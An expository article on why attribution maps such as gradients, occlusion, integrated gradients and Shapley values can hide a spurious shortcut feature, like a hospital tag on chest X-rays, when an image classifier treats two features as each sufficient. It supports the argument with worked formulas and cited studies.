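# Why attribution maps can hide a shortcut when a classifier has more than one sufficient feature

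## Shortcuts, attribution maps and sufficient features

An image classifier is a computer model that learns from labelled examples to sort pictures into categories. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and a person can rarely tell from the millions of numbers inside a network how it reaches an answer. An attribution map scores each part of a picture for its contribution to the classifier's answer. People commonly use these maps to check, among other things, whether the classifier depends on something it should ignore. This check can fail when a picture contains two features that are each sufficient for the answer, because many maps give one of them little or no credit.

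Suppose a classifier detects a lung disease in chest X-rays, where the disease appears as a lesion, a visible patch of damaged tissue. Many of the diseased patients, but few of the healthy ones, went to a specialist hospital whose equipment stamps a small tag in the corner of every X-ray. In the training images, the label "diseased" therefore goes with the lesion and, less reliably, with the tag. Real datasets can be similar. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a COVID-19 dataset in which most positive images come from a hospital specialising in pneumonia and have its name as a watermark, while most negative images do not.

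### Genuine features, spurious features and shortcuts

The lesion is a genuine feature because it is part of what the label means. The tag is a spurious feature because it correlates with the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to it. A shortcut is a model's reliance on a spurious feature. These terms follow *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey that distinguishes the correlation, a property of the data, from the shortcut, a property of the model. A classifier may ignore the tags even when its training set is full of them.

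Definitions vary a little. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, require that a spurious attribute be non-predictive of the label. *Navigating Shortcuts* objects that even a perfect correlation can be spurious. This seems right for X-rays, because a hospital tag that appeared on every diseased patient's image and no one else's would still not be a sign of the disease itself. Some features don't fit clearly into either kind. A chest drain treats a collapsed lung, so it often appears in X-rays of patients with that condition, but a network that has learned to detect drains will miss patients who haven't been treated yet. The hospital tag is a simple case, and some shortcuts have no visible mark. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists surgeons' skin markings and scanner manufacturers, but also sex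 and race, which classifiers for Alzheimer's disease can exploit through cues in brain scans that people cannot interpret.

The best-known real counterpart of the example is in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labeled "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking the pooled patients from these two hospitals by hospital alone therefore gave an AUC of 0.861, where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. A network trained on images from both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from them and 0.815 on images from the third system, in Indiana.

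That drop could have other causes, so the team also built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network scored 0.739 on new images from the training hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, its score rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals' images and fell to 0.641 on Indiana's. This is hard to explain unless the network used the hospital as evidence of disease.

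A separate network, trained to identify the hospital, was correct on more than 99.9% of the test images from Mount Sinai and NIH. Its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view to mark left and right. But the network did not need the token, since on average about 36 of the 49 regions in each map were each enough for it to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. A spurious feature in a real X-ray can therefore be spread over most of the image, a possibility the running example leaves out.

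A model can detect a tag without relying on it. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) examined a vision transformer, a network that cuts the picture into patches and has many "attention heads", each of which weights the patches differently. In 62% of 200 chest X-rays, one of the model's 144 heads put more than twice as much weight on the top-left corner, where the hospital's text sits, as on the middle of the picture. Painting over the text moved some of that weight to the lungs. Yet when they switched the head off in a model that diagnoses chest diseases, 4.9% of the predictions changed on images where the head favoured the corner and 5.2% on the others. They conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information. That may be so, but the result would look the same if the diagnosis hardly depended on the text. The painting-over test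 can't rule this out because it measured attention, not the diagnosis.

### What an attribution map is

An attribution method takes one model and one picture and assigns a number to each pixel or region. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe this as sharing out credit or blame for a single prediction. Drawing the numbers over the picture in colour produces an attribution map, also called a saliency map or heatmap.

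To say that the tag contributed something is to compare the picture with one that has no tag. There are many such pictures, because the corner could be black, grey, blurred or filled in with plausible tissue. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define attribution relative to a "baseline" input, often an all-black image. Sarpong and Commey argue that every method involves such a choice and that the scores are meaningful only relative to it. They cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

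The simplest maps are gradients. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, calculated how fast the score for a category changes as each pixel changes very slightly, and took the size of that rate as the pixel's importance. Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, adds up such rates along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual picture x. Pixel i gets

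$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha,$$

where F is the model's output, and the scores of all pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′). Grad-CAM uses gradients at a coarser scale. It takes the grids of activity in a late layer of the network, weights each grid by how strongly the category's score responds to it, and adds them into one blurry heatmap.

Other methods alter the picture and record how the output changes. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) introduced occlusion for these networks. A grey square slides over the picture, and a region scores highly if covering it lowers the probability of the correct category. Shapley-based methods add the features one at a time, in every possible order, and score each feature by the average change in output when it is added. The usual framework for this is SHAP, from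 *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017). Even a small picture has far too many orders to try, so in practice people group pixels into regions and estimate the average. LIME makes random variants of the input, fits a linear formula to the model's outputs on them, and uses each region's coefficient as its score.

Other methods search for a small region that preserves the prediction when the rest of the image is replaced with something neutral. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) treats this as the optimisation problem of finding the set of at most τ features that keeps the output closest to the original. The result is a region rather than a graded map.

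### The horse pictures

People use attribution maps to find shortcuts because ordinary testing often misses them. If the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, they have the same tags, and a classifier that relies on the tag does well on both. A map can expose the problem from a single test image, as *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out.

A widely cited case comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's reactions. The paper compares a deep neural network with an older design, the Fisher vector classifier, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. The two had similar average precision on horses, with 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the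 Fisher vector classifier.

The attribution maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the model and splits it at each step among the inputs in proportion to their contributions. The network's high scores lay on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's lay on a photographer's copyright tag in the lower left corner. About 20% of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed this in almost a decade of using the pictures.

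The team then edited the pictures. When they removed the tag, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the network's answer stayed the same. When they pasted the tag onto a sports car in a green meadow, the Fisher vector classifier classified the image as "horse". These edits make the case convincing because they show that the tag changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer, whereas the map alone was only evidence that the tag might matter.

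But the tag in the horse picture was easy to find with a map, because the evidence from the animal itself was too weak to keep the label without it. A map that gives high scores to whatever the answer depends on would almost certainly highlight the tag. Another shortcut in the same study was harder to find. The deep network recognised aeroplanes partly by the strips of uniform blue that padded their pictures to a square. The researchers missed this when they inspected its maps by hand, and found it only after a program had sorted large numbers of maps into groups.

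*ExSum* observes that people who see a high score on a watermark in an attribution map assume the watermark would score high in any image that contains it. People can also conclude from a low score on the tag that the model has no shortcut, which is the riskier inference.

### Sufficient and necessary features

A feature is sufficient for a label if the model gives that label whenever the feature is present, whatever values the other features considered take. A feature is necessary on a given input if removing it makes the model drop the label. In logic, if x is necessary for y, then y is sufficient for x, but *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) warns that x being a necessary cause of y does not imply that y is a sufficient cause of x.

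An X-ray can show the lesion, the tag, both or neither. The table compares five models on these four kinds of X-ray, with 1 meaning that the model labels the X-ray "diseased" and 0 that it does not. The weighted sum produces a score instead.

| Model | Neither | Lesion, no tag | Tag, no lesion | Both | Sufficient | Necessary when both are present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | lesion | lesion |
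| Tag only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | tag | tag |
| OR rule | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | lesion; tag | neither |
| AND rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | neither | lesion and tag |
| Weighted sum (0.6 × lesion + 0.4 × tag) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | depends on cutoff | depends on cutoff |

All five models agree on X-rays with both features and on X-rays with neither. They can differ only on X-rays with exactly one of the features.

The weighted sum best suits the idea of sharing out credit, because each feature adds a fixed amount regardless of the other. But setting a cutoff for the label turns it into one of the other rules. A cutoff of 0.3 makes it an OR rule, 0.5 makes it lesion only, and 0.9 makes it an AND rule. With more features, it can behave in ways the table doesn't cover. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, consider three features with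 weights 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 and a cutoff of 0.5. No feature is sufficient. When all three are present, removing one of the features weighted 0.1 leaves exactly 0.5, which keeps the label, but removing both loses it. So two features can substitute for each other even when neither is sufficient.

The OR rule differs from the others because neither feature is necessary on an X-ray that has both. Either the lesion or the tag is enough for the label, so a method that hides one region at a time would record no change for either, even though removing both removes the label. In the terms of *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations*, the lesion by itself is a sufficient set but not a necessary one, because removing it still leaves an important feature, the tag. The lesion and tag together are both sufficient and necessary.

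On an X-ray with both the lesion and the tag, whether the tag is a cause of the classifier's answer depends on which of two definitions is used. Mothilal and colleagues take both from the theory of causation. A but-for cause is one without which the outcome would have been different, with everything else unchanged. The tag is not a but-for cause, because the lesion alone would produce the same answer. An actual cause, in the version they use, needs only some setting of the other features under which it decides the outcome. The tag is an actual cause because it decides the label when the lesion is absent.

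The case without a lesion is the one that matters to patients, because the OR rule then diagnoses disease in a healthy person whose X-ray carries the specialist hospital's tag. Diseased patients with both a lesion and a tag get the right label, so their results give nobody a reason to look further. It remains to ask how much an attribution map of a diseased patient's X-ray, which contains both features, can reveal about the error on healthy patients, and what other evidence could show whether the classifier makes that error.

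## How the training data leave open which feature a classifier uses

People usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, but accuracy can't reveal the error on healthy patients if every tagged X-ray in the data also shows a lesion. Listing the combinations of lesion and tag in a training set and scoring each rule on them shows why.

### Counting the combinations

In a hypothetical training set of 1,000 X-rays, 500 are of diseased patients and 500 are of healthy ones. Every diseased patient's X-ray shows a lesion, and no healthy patient's does. The tag appears on a fraction q of the diseased patients' X-rays and on none of the healthy patients'. The set therefore contains 500q X-rays with both features, 500(1 − q) with only the lesion, 500 with neither, and none with only the tag.

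A rule based on these two features gives an answer for each of the four combinations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. When q = 1, the training set contains only "both" and "neither". A rule with a perfect training score must answer these two correctly, but it can give either answer for "only the lesion" and "only the tag". Four rules therefore score perfectly: follow the lesion, follow the tag, OR and AND. Their training accuracy gives no reason to expect one over another.

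When q = 0.5, there are 250 diseased X-rays without a tag. The tag-only and AND rules get all of them wrong and score 75%. The lesion-only and OR rules still score 100%. These two rules disagree only on X-rays with a tag and no lesion, and the data contain none. Collecting more data from the same source, for training or for testing, wouldn't help tell them apart, because even a million such X-rays would include none with a tag and no lesion.

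A mixed training set is one-sided if the spurious feature appears in only one class, as here. A real example is ISIC, a collection of skin photographs for cancer detection, some of which show a coloured calibration patch beside the lesion. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) used a version of it for training in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*. In that version, 5,526 of the 11,840 benign images (47%) have a patch and none of the 1,571 malignant ones do. The main risk is therefore that a classifier relying on the patch will label a cancer as benign when a patch is present.

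In a two-sided mixture, the spurious feature appears in both classes but more often in one. The chest X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH were two-sided, because both hospitals had patients with and without pneumonia. Suppose the tag is on 80% of the diseased X-rays and 20% of the healthy ones. Every combination of lesion and tag now occurs, and 200 of the 1,000 X-rays are conflict images, in which the lesion and the tag point to different labels, so only the lesion-only rule classifies every X-ray correctly.

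| Training set | Both | Lesion, no tag | Tag, no lesion | Neither | Lesion only | Tag only | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided, q = 1 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One-sided, q = 0.5 | 250 | 250 | 0 | 500 | 100% | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| Two-sided, 80% and 20% | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 100% | 80% | 90% | 90% |

### When the lesion is hard to read

So far the OR rule has only tied with the lesion-only rule, but it does better if the lesion is hard to see. Suppose the classifier reads the lesion correctly in 90% of X-rays, with or without disease and with or without a tag. The lesion-only rule then scores 90%. The OR rule makes the same mistakes, except that it always classifies diseased patients with a tag correctly. At q = 0.5 their X-rays make up a quarter of the images, so the OR rule scores 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 90% = 92.5%.

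The extra 2.5 points come from diseased patients whose lesion the classifier missed but whom it identified by their tag. Training rewards a network for identifying these patients. A hospital that compared two models on a test set from the same mixture would also choose the one with the shortcut, because it would score higher.

The OR rule's accuracy is 90% + 5% × q, and the tag-only rule's is 50% + 50% × q. Both rise with q, but the tag-only rule's rises faster. The two are equal at q = 8/9, and above that the tag-only rule, which does not use the lesion, is the most accurate.

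Log-odds make it easier to see how much a tag is worth as evidence. If a sign is r times as common in diseased patients as in healthy ones, seeing it adds ln r to the log-odds of disease. In the one-sided mixture no healthy patient has a tag, so r is infinite and the tag settles the question. In the two-sided mixture, r is 0.8/0.2 = 4 and the tag adds only ln 4, about 1.39. A positive reading of the lesion adds ln(0.9/0.1), about 2.20, so it outweighs a missing tag, and a negative reading outweighs a tag that is present. The best rule therefore follows the lesion whenever the two disagree. If the reading is graded instead of yes or no, the tag should change the label only where the lesion by itself leaves the probability of disease between 20% and 80%. (This assumes that tags and misread lesions are independent within each class.)

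So even an ideal classifier would make some use of the tag in a two-sided mixture, but that mixture limits how far the tag could mislead it, whereas the one-sided mixture does not.

### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

When several rules fit the data equally well, the training procedure determines which one the network learns. Much of the early work studied the case q = 1. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built images by stacking a handwritten digit on a small photograph. One class always paired the digit 0 with a car, and the other always paired 1 with a truck. Either half was almost enough for the task, since a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

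Four standard networks of the time used only the digits. Shuffling the photographs among the images hardly changed the networks' outputs, but shuffling the digits made their scores unrelated to the correct label. This tendency to learn the simplest rule that works is called simplicity bias. If it were always this strong, networks trained at q = 1 would use whichever feature was simpler and never learn an OR rule, so an attribution map would have only one feature to show.

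In a second experiment, Shah and colleagues gave small networks one simple feature that could predict 95% of the labels, along with many complex features that could each predict all of them. The networks still relied only on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data. They scored between 98% and 99.9% on the training data, which suggests that they memorised many of the exceptions one by one. The count of four combinations does not include this possibility. A network could fit the 250 untagged diseased X-rays at q = 0.5 without learning what a lesion looks like, although its accuracy on new patients would reveal this.

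*Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023), however, finds that complex features keep their predictive power when the simple feature is missing from whole groups of images, and compares the result to a decision tree with several levels. For the X-rays, such a tree would first check for a tag and predict "diseased" if there is one, and otherwise check for a lesion, which is the OR rule. A one-sided mixture therefore seems more likely to produce OR rules than a training set where every diseased image has the tag.

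Gradient starvation is a possible cause of simplicity bias. A network learns by adjusting its weights to reduce its error on each image, and an image that it already classifies confidently causes almost no adjustment. If the network learns one feature quickly, it therefore learns little about the other features in the images that contain it. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines feature i as starving feature j if strengthening i reduces the trained network's response to j. It proves that this happens in a simplified network with two coupled features of unequal strength, trained with cross-entropy, the standard measure of error for classifiers.

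The term comes from Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, who analysed exactly the one-sided mixture. One feature is in every image of a class, another is in a fraction q of them, and neither is in the other class. Write A for what the lesion adds to the network's score for "diseased" and B for what the tag adds. Every diseased image pushes A up, but only the tagged ones push B up, and those are the images that the network becomes confident about soonest, since they have both features. B therefore never exceeds qA, provided that this holds at the start. If training stops once the lesion alone gives a probability of 1 − δ, then A = ln((1 − δ)/δ) and

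$$P(\text{diseased} \mid \text{tag alone}) \le \frac{1}{1+e^{-q\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}}.$$

With a required confidence of 99%, the limit is 91% at q = 0.5, 71% at q = 0.2 and 61% at q = 0.1.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues present this as a failure to learn, because the rarer feature is a perfect sign of its class and yet the network's predictions from it remain uncertain. But the tag still works as a shortcut, because B is always above zero in their model, so the tag alone gives a probability above 50% and the network outputs "diseased". Even with a perfectly clear lesion, training produces an OR rule, although the tag counts for less than the lesion.

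How far this carries over to real X-rays is uncertain. The proof relies on strong assumptions, including that the network is small and that each neuron already responds to only one class when training starts. The "tag alone" input also contains no sign of health, whereas a real X-ray of a healthy patient shows clear lungs. At q = 0.1 the tag multiplies the odds of disease by at most 1.6, which clear lungs would probably outweigh. At q = 0.5 it can multiply the odds by almost 10.

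### Availability and predictivity

"Simple" is a vague word for what makes a network use one feature rather than another. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties that earlier work tended to conflate. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label in the training data. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. A tag on half of the diseased patients is less predictive than the lesion, but it could be more available because it always looks the same.

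The experiment used artificial data to vary a feature's availability and predictiveness independently. Each example had one of two labels and two hidden numbers, a core feature and a potential shortcut. The sign of the core feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the sign of the shortcut matched it between 50% and 90%. The procedure then turned each number into a pattern across 100 inputs and added the two patterns together. Multiplying the shortcut's pattern by a constant, up to 64 times the core feature's, made the shortcut more available without making it more predictive.

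The team trained the networks on 3,200 examples and tested them on a grid of 900 that covered all combinations of the two features, including those that were rare in training. They measured how much more closely a network's answers followed the shortcut than the core feature. They then subtracted the same figure for the statistically best classifier, because some use of a spurious feature can be optimal, as in the two-sided mixture. The resulting shortcut bias can range from −1 to 1, and one network they show in detail had a bias of 0.53.

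When both features were 90% predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they relied on the shortcut even though it was less predictive. This bias was stronger in deeper networks. Purely linear networks had little of it, but adding a single nonlinear layer was enough to produce it. Similarly, a mathematical analysis of very wide two-layer networks found no bias in linear ones, while those with the common ReLU nonlinearity always favoured the more available of two equally predictive features. The analysis relies on several approximations.

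Hermann and colleagues also tested image classifiers. In one experiment, the colour of a circle and the colour of a square each predicted the label, and the researchers varied the availability of each feature by changing the size of its shape. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied too much on the circle when the circle was four times as large as the square, even when the square was more predictive. Another experiment used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Enlarging the bird, removing parts of the background and turning the background grey each made the networks depend more on the bird.

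A hospital tag is smaller than most lesions, so by size alone it should be less available. But Hermann and colleagues also found more bias when the core feature took more processing steps to recover than the shortcut did. Since a tag doesn't vary in shape, place or contrast as lesions do, it would be reasonable to expect the tag to be more available, though their experiments don't include anything like a small fixed mark.

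### The amount of data and the training settings

More recent work tries to predict when a network will move from one feature to another. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a problem of sending a message. Suppose the recipient has the N training images but not their labels. The sender can describe a rule and then correct its mistakes, at a total cost of

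$$L + N \cdot D,$$

where L is the number of bits that describe the rule and D is the average number of bits per image needed to correct it. A complex rule C becomes cheaper than a simple rule S once

$$N > \frac{L_C - L_S}{D_S - D_C}.$$

The team tested the hypothesis that a trained network uses whichever rule gives the shortest description of its training set, which depends on the size of that set. They used handwritten digits labelled by whether the digit was below or above 5. The digit's colour was a simple but less reliable feature. In other versions, a narrow watermark was very reliable but hard to learn, because it came from a large bank of random patterns. They estimated L from how quickly a network learned each feature by itself. The predicted training set sizes at which networks would switch features had a correlation of 0.976 with the observed sizes.

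With more data, the networks switched from using colour, a shortcut, to using the shape of the digit. In the watermark experiments, though, they switched from the shape to the watermark. Extra data from the same source can therefore make a network start using a shortcut as well as stop using one.

For the X-rays, the formula suggests a different answer from the gradient calculation of 2018. If the lesion is clear and q = 0.5, the lesion-only and OR rules both need no corrections, so a network should learn the lesion-only rule because its description is shorter. The OR rule saves enough corrections to offset its extra length only when the lesion is hard to read. The gradient calculation gives the tag some weight in either case, because every tagged image increases the weight of every feature it contains. The experiments on digits don't settle the disagreement, because Marty and colleagues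 compare only rules that use separate features, which excludes the OR rule. They do report that real networks switch gradually and may use both features near the switching point.

Training settings unrelated to the data can also affect which feature a network uses. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, also used coloured digits and found that the networks learned colour early in training, while the digit's shape became dominant only later. Adding random noise to the images increased the reliance on colour, which is consistent with the 92.5% calculation, since noise makes a shape harder to read. Training on smaller batches of images reduced that reliance. The researchers attribute this to the randomness of small batches, but their theory assumes that the network contains separate parts for the two features. Whatever the explanation,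 two teams could train the same network on the same X-rays with different settings, get the same accuracy and end up with different rules.

### Which features networks encode, and where

A network that uses one feature for its answer may still retain the other. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) studied a shortcut similar to the hospital tag. They blended a small handwritten digit into the upper-left corner of photographs from ten categories, with a different digit for each category. When tested on photographs with random digits, a ResNet-18 had an error rate of 4.3% if the digits had also been random in training. The error rate rose to 11.5% when the digit matched the category in about 15 of every 16 training images, and to 25.3% when it matched in about 127 of every 128.

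To find out which layers were responsible, they trained some layers of each network on photographs with matching digits and the rest on photographs with random digits. No single block of layers accounted for the whole effect, though most of the encoding of the spurious feature happened in the earlier and middle blocks. But when only the last layer was trained on random digits, at least three quarters of the added error disappeared in all four types of network, so the layers below must still have been passing on most of the information needed to recognise the object. *SpurAudio* (2026) reports a related result for sound, in which spurious background noise affected accuracy even when classification used only the first layer's output.

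Le and colleagues found signs that a classifier used both features even at q = 1. They trained a ResNet-18 on a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird was on water and every landbird was on land, then tested it with the backgrounds swapped. It correctly classified 22% of the waterbirds on land. It labelled 99% of the landbirds on land correctly, so if it had used only the background, it would have classified only about 1% of the waterbirds there correctly. The bird evidently had some influence, although the background alone would have been enough in training. When 5% of the training images in each class had the wrong background, accuracy for waterbirds on land rose to 46%, and at 25% it rose to 74%.

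This is much milder than the extreme simplicity bias reported in 2020. One likely reason is that these networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs, so they started with features useful for recognising birds. In the terms of Marty and colleagues, pretraining makes the complex rule easier to describe.

ISIC is the closest real match to the one-sided mixture. Le and colleagues created the missing combination at test time by inserting patches into malignant images. Their ResNet-18 correctly classified 57% of the malignant images without a patch and 37% of those with one. It would have classified none of the patched images correctly if it had followed a strict OR rule for "benign", and about 57% if it had not used patches at all. The patch therefore made a "benign" classification more likely but didn't always determine it. Other networks did worse, with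 accuracy on their worst group as low as 12%.

The team then looked for the neurons responsible, using what they call the neuron spurious score. For each neuron in the layer before the output, they made a Grad-CAM heatmap, kept the region above a threshold, and calculated what share of that region lay on the patch:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\sum b_{ij}\odot m_j}{\sum b_{ij}},$$

where b_ij marks the pixels that neuron i highlights in image j, and m_j marks the pixels of the patch. In the ResNet-18 the scores ran from 0 to 0.8. Many neurons were in the middle, and their heatmaps moved between the patch and the lesion from one image to the next.

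Switching off the neurons with scores above 0.7 raised accuracy on malignant images with a patch by only three percentage points, from 37% to 40%. Retraining the last layer on group-balanced data raised accuracy on the worst group to 71%, while the average neuron score barely changed. This fits Tsoy and Konstantinov's finding that the last layer plays a large part in determining which encoded feature the classifier uses.

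The score is calculated from attribution maps, so it can mislead when used to find shortcuts. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, was less accurate than the ResNet-18 on the worst group (16% against 37%), although its lower average score (0.23 against 0.40) would suggest less attention to the patch. The transformer's heatmaps were more spread out, which lowers the score whether or not the network depends on the patch.

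Le and colleagues also kept the ResNet-18's weights fixed and learned which connections could be removed, using training data that left out one group of images. When they left out benign images without a patch, the reduced network recognised only 18% of such images, down from 92%, but still recognised 99% of benign images with a patch. When they left out benign images with a patch, the reduced network treated images with and without patches nearly alike, and it also recognised more than 90% of benign images with a patch. They conclude that the network can classify a benign image with a patch through either of two sets of connections, one for the patch and one for benign skin.

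The evidence that this is an OR rule inside a trained network is less clear than it seems. The first reduced network still recognised 62% of the malignant images with a patch, so a patch alone was often not enough to make it answer "benign". It behaved more like an AND rule that required both a patch and harmless-looking skin for that answer. The search also chose connections to fit data from which the unpatched benign images had been removed, so the patch separated the classes perfectly. The search therefore shows that the original network contained connections that could implement several rules, but not how that network combined the patch and the skin before any connections were removed.

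## How attribution methods divide credit between two sufficient features

Connections inside a trained network give only indirect evidence of an OR rule, so it is hard to know what an attribution map of that network ought to show. A formula avoids this difficulty, because the rule is plain from the start and the scores take only a few lines of arithmetic. Let g be 1 when an X-ray shows the lesion and 0 when it does not, and let s stand for the tag in the same way. The OR rule is

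$$f(g,s) = 1-(1-g)(1-s),$$

which is 0 when both features are missing and 1 otherwise. The X-ray to explain comes from a diseased patient and has both features, so g = s = 1. The baseline has neither. Values between 0 and 1 stand for features that have partly faded, which matters for methods that use gradients.

### The OR rule

The gradient for the tag is 1 − g, which is 0 because the lesion is present. Occlusion also gives the tag 0, since f(1,1) − f(1,0) = 1 − 1 = 0. Both methods also give the lesion 0, so neither feature gets any credit even though the model predicts disease with probability 1.

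Integrated gradients start from the baseline and bring in both features together. When both have reached strength α, the gradient for the tag is 1 − α, and its average over the path is

$$\int_0^1 (1-\alpha)\,d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The tag has a large effect early on, when the lesion is still faint, and almost none at the end. Shapley values average each feature's effect over the two possible orders of adding the features. The tag raises the output from 0 to 1 if it is added first and changes nothing if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 1/2, as is the lesion's.

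LIME can split the credit equally or give neither feature any, depending on how it weights altered versions of the X-ray. If it weights the four versions (both features, lesion only, tag only, neither) equally, the best-fitting linear formula gives each feature 1/2. But LIME usually gives more weight to versions that are close to the original, and the version with neither feature is the furthest away. As the weight of that version approaches 0, the fit depends only on versions with an output of 1, so both scores fall to 0, as with occlusion.

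Integrated gradients don't always give the tag half of the credit either. Many image networks contain max-pooling units, which pass on only the largest of their inputs. Suppose the output is max(g, s), where g is a lesion of strength 1 and s is a tag of strength 0.9. The lesion is the larger input along the whole path from the baseline, so it gets a score of 1 and the tag gets 0, although the tag alone would give an output of 0.9. The Shapley values are 0.55 for the lesion and 0.45 for the tag. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a similar disagreement for the minimum of two features, where integrated gradients credit only the smaller one and Shapley values split the credit equally. They call a preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective". The choice seems less subjective when the goal is to find shortcuts, because a score of 0 hides a tag that could produce the diagnosis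 by itself.

### The AND rule and the interaction term

For the AND rule, f = gs, the gradient and occlusion give the tag full credit instead of none. The tag's gradient is g = 1, and removing the tag lowers the output from 1 to 0. The lesion also scores 1 under each method, so the two features' scores add up to twice the output. Integrated gradients give the tag ∫α dα = 1/2. In the Shapley calculation, the tag adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, which again averages to 1/2.

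| Model | Gradient (lesion, tag) | Occlusion (lesion, tag) | Integrated gradients (lesion, tag) | Shapley (lesion, tag) | Effect of adding the tag to the baseline | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion only | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tag only | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OR rule | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 1 | −1 |
| AND rule | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 0 | +1 |
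| Weighted sum | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values thus give the same score to a tag that can produce a diagnosis by itself and a tag that does nothing by itself. This follows from two properties usually considered strengths of these methods. Their scores are complete, meaning they add up to f(1,1) − f(0,0), which is 1 under either rule. They also give two features equal scores if swapping the features leaves the model unchanged. Each score must therefore be 1/2, and any other method with both properties would give the same result.

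The interaction term separates the two rules:

$$f(1,1)-f(1,0)-f(0,1)+f(0,0).$$

The interaction term is the tag's effect when the lesion is present minus its effect when the lesion is absent. It is −1 under the OR rule, where either feature can replace the other, and +1 under the AND rule, where both are required. Calculating it takes the model's output for an X-ray with a tag and no lesion. A one-sided training set has no such conflict image, so someone has to make one by editing an X-ray.

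The sign of the interaction term can still mislead when the X-ray being explained has only one of the features. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) compares an OR rule on an input where both features are high with an AND rule on an input where only one is high. Missing values come from background inputs in which each feature is high half of the time. The interaction term is −0.25 in both cases (1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 for the OR rule and 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 for the AND rule), even though one feature makes the other unnecessary under the OR rule and the low feature blocks the high one under the AND rule.

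### Saturation

Most classifiers output a probability that comes close to 1 without reaching it. A more realistic model is

$$p=\sigma(-3+8g+6s),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The number in brackets is the logit, or log-odds, of disease. The lesion counts for more than the tag here, but either is sufficient at a cutoff of 50%.

| | No tag | Tag |
|---|---|---|
| No lesion | 0.047 | 0.953 |
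| Lesion | 0.993 | 0.99998 |

Hiding the tag on the diseased patient's X-ray lowers p by 0.007. Adding the same tag to a healthy patient's X-ray raises p from 0.047 to 0.953, a change more than 130 times as large. The tag has so little effect on the diseased patient's X-ray because of saturation, meaning that the lesion has already brought the output close to its maximum. The tag's Shapley value is the average of its two effects, (0.905 + 0.007)/2, or about 0.46.

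Scoring the logit instead of the probability restores the tag's weight in this model, because the logit has no maximum. Hiding the tag lowers the logit from 11 to 5, and adding it to the healthy X-ray raises the logit from −3 to 3, a change of 6 in both cases. The gradient, occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give 8 for the lesion and 6 for the tag.

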